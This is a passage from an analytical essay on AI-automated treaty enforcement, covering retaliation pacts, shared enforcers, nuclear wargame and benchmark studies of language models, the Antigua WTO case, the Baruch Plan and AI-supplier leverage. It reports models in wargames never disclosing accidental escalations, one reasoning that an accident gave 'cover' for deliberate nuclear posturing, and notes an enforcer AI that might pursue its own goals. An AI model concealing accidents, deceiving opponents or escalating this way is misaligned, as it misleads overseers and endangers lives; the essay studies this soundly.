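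Those surveys tested how people respond to automated threats, but in a retaliation pact the other side would also be an AI. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

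Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. It picked from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game.

Payne concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and either escalated or held steady after the other 208 (73%). The published totals don't separate escalating from holding steady, so the 73% overstates how often threats backfired. A threat such as "do not advance any further" succeeds if the opponent holds steady, and deterring treaty violations mostly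 involves threats of this kind. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out.

Nuclear actions did little better at getting opponents to de-escalate, which happened after 25% of the 268 actions at or above the level of nuclear signalling. Once a model had crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time in the main results and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in the appendix. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action chosen was to return to the starting positions, which models did 45 times, about 7% of all choices.

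The scoring must explain some of this. A model lost territory if it conceded while its opponent pressed on, and several scenarios told the players that backing down would bring disaster. The treaty's designers could instead pay a state for returning to compliance, for example by giving back part of its deposit.

### Accidents that only one side could see

The accidents are more relevant to a treaty. When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the game sometimes replaced it with one up to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action was replaced was told about the accident.

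Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. The game prompted the affected models to consider telling their opponents, but none ever said that an escalation had been unintended. Some saw an advantage in silence, and Claude reasoned in one game that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". When opponents saw an accident, they treated it as a sign of aggression or bad character. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident escalated to strategic nuclear war.

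GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in only 17% of its open-ended games. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold in every game and won six of eight. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, so Payne can't isolate the effect of time pressure. But a treaty that threatens to take away a state's chips unless it complies by a set date also creates a deadline, and a model that was restrained in testing might not stay restrained as that date approaches.

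Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, which would undercut the steering-wheel argument. The evidence is three games, one for each model playing itself. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. Claude escalated first because it predicted that its rival would escalate. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly, yet their game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which had little credibility, reached the nuclear level on the first turn. With so few games, one of which contradicts the reported pattern, the results seem to show only that high credibility doesn't guarantee restraint.

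### A check against a larger benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) was a much larger test. It used 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Changing the country and adding sentences turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts, and each of eight models received every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

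The models chose nuclear use in under 2% of these answers, while at least one side crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 95% of Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole games, which averaged about 31 choices each. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap may come from the scoring and from each side reacting to the other. The benchmark's single questions can't capture those reactions, so it can't confirm or refute Payne's findings about how opponents respond to threats.

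The study does support Payne's finding that models readily make nuclear threats. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of escalation answers. The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies, did this on 21%. A state can't honestly publish its rule for punishment if its AI might give a different answer when asked again, which is another reason to keep that rule out of a language model.

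Newer models have since replaced all three in Payne's study, as well as the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the benchmark. By December 2026 those companies' leading public models were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and neither study shows how these would behave.

### When each side counts the other's penalty as a violation

In a retaliation pact, state B's AI may treat state A's penalty as a new violation and punish it. This can grow into an arms race even if both states want only to match what the other did. Suppose B builds 50 drones above the treaty's cap, and each AI overestimates the other side's excess by 20%, perhaps because it counts some doubtful drones as weapons. A's AI counts 60, so A builds 60. B's AI counts those as 72, so B builds 72. A then builds 86 and B builds 104, so the excess has more than doubled after four responses. With drones, this escalation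 would take years. With cyberattacks that took minutes to launch, it could happen before anyone in either government had read the first report.

States can reduce the risk that a penalty will be punished as a new violation. They can attach a notice to every penalty identifying the violation it answers, and agree that a penalty with a valid notice isn't a violation. This works as long as the punished state accepts that it committed the violation. If it thinks the charge was false, it will think the notice is false as well.

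They also need a way to report accidents, since Payne's models never reported one unprompted. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an agreement modelled partly on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the Cold War deal on encounters between American and Soviet ships, to keep accidents with AI-enabled systems from escalating. Every cheater would claim an accident if doing so carried no penalty. The treaty could therefore require B to scrap the 50 drones within, say, two weeks of reporting them before accepting the excuse, which a state that had built them on purpose would be reluctant to do.

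### Punishing a nuclear-armed state

With a shared enforcer, the exchange can end after one penalty. The enforcer takes B's deposit and A does nothing, so B has no new act by A to punish. Even if the enforcer overestimates the excess by 20%, the error happens once and doesn't grow through repeated retaliation.

This advantage may disappear if the penalty is a military strike and B has nuclear weapons. B's commanders would see missiles approaching and could not be sure whether the target was one data centre or their nuclear forces. In one scenario from Payne's games, each side heard that the other was about to attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war by the fourth turn. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points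 for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2. Human leaders might be much more careful, but the safety of every automated strike would depend on their caution.

B would also have to decide whom to retaliate against. An AI enforcer has no cities to lose, so B's nuclear weapons may not deter it, which makes its threat credible. But B could still target the countries that host the enforcer's computers or missiles, or the rival that benefits from the ruling. Host countries would know this in advance and might refuse to host it. If each of the enforcer's strikes carried a 5% risk of a nuclear reply, five strikes would carry a 23% chance of at least one.

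Cutting off computing power is less likely to look like war, but B might still think an attack was about to begin if its early-warning or nuclear command systems ran on the chips that the enforcer switched off. The treaty would have to require that those systems run on separate chips that the enforcer couldn't switch off, and inspectors would have to check that B wasn't hiding forbidden work on them.

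### Capping the size of the response

The most direct stopping rule is a cap that makes each penalty smaller than the offence. With δ at 0.9, A can forgive at most 26% of violations, so if a smaller penalty does proportionately less harm, it must be at least 74% of the offence to deter B. If both sides overestimate each other's actions by 20%, the penalty must also be below 83% of the offence for the exchange to die out. A cap of 80% narrowly meets both conditions, and an excess of 50 drones would shrink to 48, then 46, and so on. If the sides overestimated each other's actions by 35% or more, no cap would both deter cheating and let the exchange die out.

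With a cap on retaliation, the AI can still respond at once, but its threat is weaker against violations that bring an unusually large gain. A shared enforcer can set penalties well above 100%, because nobody responds with penalties of their own.

### Waiting before acting

A cooling-off delay weakens deterrence much less if B must freeze the disputed factory in the meantime. If the response comes six months later than usual, the smallest response that deters B rises from 74% of the offence to 78% with a freeze. If B can keep gaining from the violation, it rises to 113%, which is too large for a retaliation pact to use safely. Requiring a freeze therefore helps more than shortening the delay. A freeze also does less harm than a penalty if B turns out to be innocent.

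### Requiring human approval

Requiring human approval makes retaliation less credible because B may expect the human to refuse. The next table shows how sure B must be that the response will come, again with δ at 0.9.

| Response as a share of the offence | How sure B must be that it will come |
|---|---|
| 80% | 93% |
| 100% | 74% |
| 125% | 59% |
| 150% | 49% |

A retaliation pact that keeps to the 80% cap works only if there is little doubt that its leaders will act. A shared enforcer could let its members cancel penalties fairly often and make up for this with larger deposits. Leaders will probably let more penalties through if they must step in to stop each one than if they must sign each one, and B will expect this.

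Respondents in the first British survey were told that a computer would make the final decision. The second survey left that sentence out because a real system might have an override, and the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The effect on perceived credibility remained, and the MPs were less willing to cross the line even with the softer wording. An automatic system with an override may therefore keep some deterrent value, though the surveys did not test an override directly.

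Some states have already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. A US defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to make them, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, Donald Trump had not rescinded the agreement. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having promised human control in some form, but Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has made no such pledge. One difficulty is that states have no shared definition of "human control" or "human in the loop", as SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) points out. A treaty would have to specify who approves, what evidence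 they see and how long they have, since an officer with ten seconds to confirm a computer's recommendation will usually confirm it.

According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates has asked for longer decision times and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. A two-person rule for treaty penalties would protect against one reckless official, but it would also give B two people to frighten or persuade. If each independently approved 90% of justified penalties, only 81% would go ahead, below the 93% needed for an 80% response.

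### Starting with money and trade

A treaty can also require non-military penalties first. These are somewhat slower, because a tariff can take months to hurt. But B is unlikely to mistake a frozen bank account for a nuclear attack, and has more reason to believe that leaders will carry out the penalty.

Automation adds most to the threats that are most dangerous to automate. A computer makes a nuclear threat more believable because no sane leader would want to carry it out. It adds less to the threat of a tariff, which leaders are more willing to impose. States could automate the first steps, such as a freeze, a seized deposit and a tariff, and leave any military response to people. But if a violation could win a war within weeks, leaders would still have to choose between a military strike and accepting defeat.

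## Who gains leverage over whom

A state that can punish cheating can usually also threaten a partner that has done nothing wrong. An enforcement arrangement therefore affects what each state gets in peacetime, even if nobody breaks the treaty.

Suppose two states negotiate over how to divide 10 points a year, perhaps the gains from trading and not arming against each other. Without a deal, the strong state gets 4 and the weak one gets 1. If the weak state proposed 5 each, the strong state would lose only 1 by walking out, while the weak state would lose 4. This gives the strong state leverage, which is the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose more without a deal. The usual prediction is that each state gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the 5 points the deal adds. The strong state then gets 6.5 and the weak one 3.5, and each would lose 2.5 by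 walking out.

If a shared enforcer removes both threats, neither state can gain by arming or by cutting the other off. Both then get the same without a deal, say 0, so they split the 10 points evenly. The strong state would lose 1.5 points a year by accepting such an enforcer, so it refuses.

The enforcer might also save both states money. If this raised the total from 10 to 12, an even split would give the strong state 6, less than the 6.5 it gets without the enforcer. It would accept an even split only if the total rose to at least 13. Otherwise it would insist on writing its advantage into the treaty, for example as a higher cap on its weapons. With a total of 12, sharing the extra 2 points equally would give the strong state 7.5 and the weak one 4.5.

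The weak state is then better off than before but just as far behind. It may still want the treaty, because a retaliation pact could widen the gap. If better AI let the strong state cut the weak state's no-deal payoff from 1 to 0, the split of the original 10 points would shift to 7 for the strong state and 3 for the weak one, even though neither had punished the other.

### Antigua's case against the United States

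In trade disputes, the WTO rules on the complaint, but the injured country has to retaliate itself. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, had an online gambling industry with many American customers. In 2003, after the US began prosecuting foreign gambling companies, Antigua complained to the WTO.

Antigua and Barbuda won its case against the US over online gambling. The WTO's appeal judges found in 2005 that the US had promised to open its gambling market. They accepted that the US could ban online betting to protect public morals, but found that the US had not shown that its bans treated foreign and American companies alike when they took bets on horse races. The US had until April 2006 to comply, and in 2007 another panel found that it hadn't.

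Antigua then asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In their statement to the arbitrator, USTR's *United States* (2007), American negotiators replied that this was nearly four times the size of Antigua's economy and put Antigua's loss at no more than $500,000. The arbitrator's decision, the WTO's *United States* (2007), set the figure at $21 million, less than the US economy produces in a minute.

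Antigua also struggled to find anything to retaliate with. It bought about $102 million of services a year from the US, so in theory it could have restricted $21 million of them. But it argued that if it shut out American telephone companies, for example, its own citizens would pay more, with no noticeable effect on the US. The arbitrator accepted that retaliation can hurt a small country more than its target, and let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights, such as copyrights, instead. The WTO gave formal permission on 28 January 2013 (Raja, *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute*).

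Antigua had still not used this permission or received any payment by January 2025, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). Its ambassador had put its losses by 2018 at $315 million, more than a quarter of a year's economic output. The US said it had made repeated offers and that Antigua's demands were extreme. Antigua said the American offer came to less than $2 million, less than it had spent bringing the case (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). In August 2026 the New York newspaper Amsterdam News reported that the US was still refusing to pay. The WTO never ordered the US to pay, since the $21 million is only a limit on Antigua's retaliation.

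Wohl, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, writes that suspending intellectual property rights may give small countries more leverage but can be difficult and costly. Antigua had other reasons for caution. The official who discussed the case in 2025 called the US "still our most important trading partner".

An automated pact could have removed Antigua's hesitation by suspending the copyrights in 2013, whatever Washington threatened. But the US could have responded outside the treaty, for instance by discouraging tourists from visiting Antigua, and Antigua would have had no way to stop its own retaliation.

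The invented weapons treaty has the same weakness if one state is much smaller. Suppose A is the smaller state, and its full response leaves B with 2.5 points a year instead of 1. B then complies only if its δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8. A still faces B's full response, so it complies if its δ is at least 0.5. If both have a δ of 0.7, A complies but B violates the treaty.

A strong state can also disable a shared judge. In September 2026 the US blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The blockade has lasted six years. A country that loses a case can now appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the ruling unresolved.

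### How far the trade evidence carries over

Antigua is an extreme case. Its prime minister, quoted in WIC News' *Browne* (2018), said the American economy was 20,000 times larger. The US and China could hurt each other badly, so a retaliation pact between them would be much less lopsided. Trade rules also limit retaliation to the injured country's loss, which may be far less than the offender gains. An AI treaty could allow larger penalties.

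Military leverage also depends less on the size of a country's economy. North Korea is poor, but its nuclear weapons make other states careful. A small country may also control something the AI industry can't do without. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government could make a serious threat in a retaliation pact. However, ASML relies on American parts, which gives Washington a say too.

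In other ways, enforcement is easier in trade. The American gambling laws were public, so Antigua didn't need to detect a violation, and it could survive years of legal argument. A state whose rival was secretly building AI weapons might not survive that long. The case is therefore weak evidence about deterrence between equals, but it suggests that a favourable ruling gives a state little leverage if it can't hurt the offender and nobody else will help.

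### The Baruch Plan

A shared enforcer holding an American deposit could have paid Antigua $21 million a year at no risk to Antigua. But the US would have had to agree to this in advance, and strong states rarely accept such terms.

In 1946 the US, the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to accept international control of it. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, control uranium supplies, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives.

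Baruch wanted punishment to be swift and certain, so his plan would have removed the Security Council veto, but only for atomic violations. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate" their promises, he said.

The US would have kept two advantages under the plan, even though formally no state could have vetoed atomic punishments or been exempt from them. First, it would have given up control in stages and kept its bombs until the new system was working, so it would have remained the only nuclear power until then. Second, the authority would have decided by majority vote, and nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, points out that the US could expect to win most votes. When the commission voted on a version of the plan that December, ten members supported it and the other two, the Soviet Union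 and Poland, abstained.

The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing ones. Gromyko rejected the American plan in July. Each government was asking the other to give up its leverage first. The American plan would have stopped Soviet bomb research while the US still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have made the US destroy its bombs before anyone could reliably check what Soviet scientists were doing.

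Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, which it tested in 1949. A state that expected to catch up within a few years had little reason to sign a permanent agreement while it was behind.

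### What the veto bought

The great powers accepted the Security Council because each of them could block any action against itself. At the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, smaller countries objected to the veto, but the great powers made clear that there would be no UN without it. The resulting enforcer could act against smaller countries, but not against the five permanent members or anyone that one of them chose to protect. The snapback procedure bypassed the veto for sanctions on Iran, but only because all five had agreed to it beforehand.

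For weak states, exempting a strong state from punishment is worse than giving it a higher limit. Suppose a treaty allows a strong state, A, 650 autonomous weapons and a weak state, B, only 350. The limits are unequal, but a shared enforcer can still punish A for building 700. If the treaty instead allows each state 500 and lets A veto penalties, A can exceed its limit without being punished. A might well prefer the second treaty, which looks fairer and constrains it less.

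The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 openly set unequal limits on battleship tonnage for the US, Britain and Japan, in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, which it could do because the treaty had no enforcer.

### Who could control the enforcer

Even if a treaty treats its members equally, some of them may gain leverage from their role in building or running the enforcer.

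| Who | How they could misuse the enforcer |
|---|---|
| Its designers | Train it to favour one side, or leave a hidden way to command it |
| The country that hosts its hardware | Seize the computers or cut off their power |
| Those who can update it | Change how it judges cases, or block a repair |
| Those who supply its data | Report their rivals' violations and leave out their own |
| The AI itself | Pursue its own goals at its members' expense |

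A state can benefit from such a position without using it. Suppose the strong state hosts the enforcer and has a 40% chance of seizing it and taking all 10 points. If the host loses nothing by failing, it can expect 4 points without a deal, and the weak state can expect 0. The host can therefore demand 7 and leave the weak state with 3, less than the 3.5 it got before there was an enforcer.

Baruch wanted to spread the atomic authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, but he also warned that a country that seized one of the plants might be able to build a bomb within 12 months. An AI enforcer could be harder to seize if no single site could run it alone. But any country hosting an essential part could then shut down the whole system.

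Leverage that comes from controlling data is harder to notice. Suppose the enforcer relies on A's satellites, so it catches 90% of B's violations and only 30% of A's. If a state caught cheating loses a deposit of 4 points, B loses 3.6 points on average when it cheats, and A loses only 1.2. Either state gains 2 points by cheating while the other complies, so B complies and A cheats. This can happen even if everything A reports about B is true and the enforcer judges all the evidence fairly. The members could reduce the problem by having each state's sensors watch the other and sending neutral inspectors to both.

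The enforcer might also exploit its members, either because it has goals of its own, like the fictional Consensus-1, or because its human managers do. How much it can take depends on how much members would lose by leaving. In the weapons treaty, each state gets 3 points a year under the cap and 1 in an arms race, so it would tolerate losing up to 2 points a year before leaving. A state that had handed over its weapons and would get 0 outside the treaty would tolerate losing up to 3. If the enforcer also punished states for leaving, it could take even more.

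Members could protect themselves by keeping enough weapons to make leaving bearable. But they could also use those weapons to threaten each other, which the enforcer was supposed to prevent.

### Locking in today's winners

The five permanent seats on the Security Council have belonged to the same countries since 1945, apart from changes of government and Russia's succession to the Soviet Union. India, the world's most populous country, doesn't have one. Any amendment to the Charter needs the approval of all five permanent members.

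An AI enforcer could be even harder to change. It wouldn't age, and if it held all the decisive weapons, no rival could overtake it. It might also serve the interests of the leaders who set it up, rather than those of their countries, and keep those leaders in power at home.

A rising state has the most to lose from a permanent treaty. Suppose the weak state in the bargaining example expects to change places with the strong one in ten years. Without an enforcer, it would get 3.5 a year until then and 6.5 a year afterwards. With δ at 0.9, that is worth about 45.5. A permanent treaty that gave it 4.5 a year would be worth only 45, so the state would narrowly prefer to wait.

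The strong state has reason to offer more. It expects its own share to fall from 6.5 to 3.5, so waiting is worth about 54.5 to it, or 5.45 a year. If both states foresee the change, they could split the gain from a permanent treaty by giving the strong state about 6.45 a year and the weak one 5.55. But they would have to agree on a forecast first, and few people can say which country will lead in AI ten years from now. Once the treaty was in force, the enforcer would hold them to the shares based on that forecast, even if it turned out badly wrong.

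An end date would limit the damage. A shared enforcer with large enough deposits would still deter cheating in the final year, unlike a retaliation pact, so states could sign for, say, 15 years and then renegotiate their shares. If the enforcer held only money, they could be confident that the arrangement would end on time, but if it held an army, they would have to rely on it to hand the army back.

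### Leverage for those who supply the AI

If each state runs its own automated retaliation, there is no shared enforcer to capture. But few states can build the best AI models themselves, so the others would have to get their retaliation AI from a handful of companies, mostly in the US and China. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, suggests that even a superpower worries about such dependence.

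Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. When the company refused to relax them, the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

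The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in its court case with Anthropic, argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter important technology is a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might withdraw Claude at any time because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic said that it couldn't control its models after deployment. Even if that is true, a model keeps the restrictions it learned in training, so a supplier can influence how its customer fights without controlling the model remotely.

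Governments clearly have leverage over their suppliers too. Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon isn't over. Anthropic won a parallel case in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, and that the government's interest in working with Anthropic on a newer model didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider September's ruling. It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

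A small country would have much less leverage over its AI supplier than the Pentagon does, because the Pentagon is a huge customer with several other American suppliers to choose from. A small country that rented its retaliation AI from an American company would have to worry about both the company's restrictions and the US government ordering the company to interfere. In the bargaining example, if the strong state could disable the weak one's AI in a crisis, the strong state's payoff without a deal might rise from 4 to 5 and the weak state's might fall from 1 to 0. The strong state would then get 7.5 of the 10 points and the weak one 2.5.

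The dispute is also a bad sign for proposals to use AI agents that refuse orders that would break a treaty. The Pentagon excluded Claude partly because the model had refused orders. A government might find refusals easier to accept if it had agreed to them in a treaty, but its generals would still worry that the agents might misread a lawful order in an emergency.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose giving suppliers a formal role through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that let outsiders tell military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government business and keep access to valuable markets. The cartel could make violations easier to detect, but countries outside it would have to follow standards written by the suppliers they depend on.

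States can reduce their dependence on AI suppliers by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A supplier can't withdraw a model that its customer already has. However, it could have hidden a fault in the model, and the customer still needs chips. Keeping the rules for punishment in ordinary programs would also help. A supplier could still stop the system from detecting violations or cause a false alarm, but it couldn't change the penalties.

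A retaliation pact probably gives any single supplier less leverage than a shared enforcer would. The pact's members can buy from different companies, while everyone under a shared enforcer depends on the same system. But if only American and Chinese companies make the best models, most states will mainly be choosing which of the two countries to depend on.
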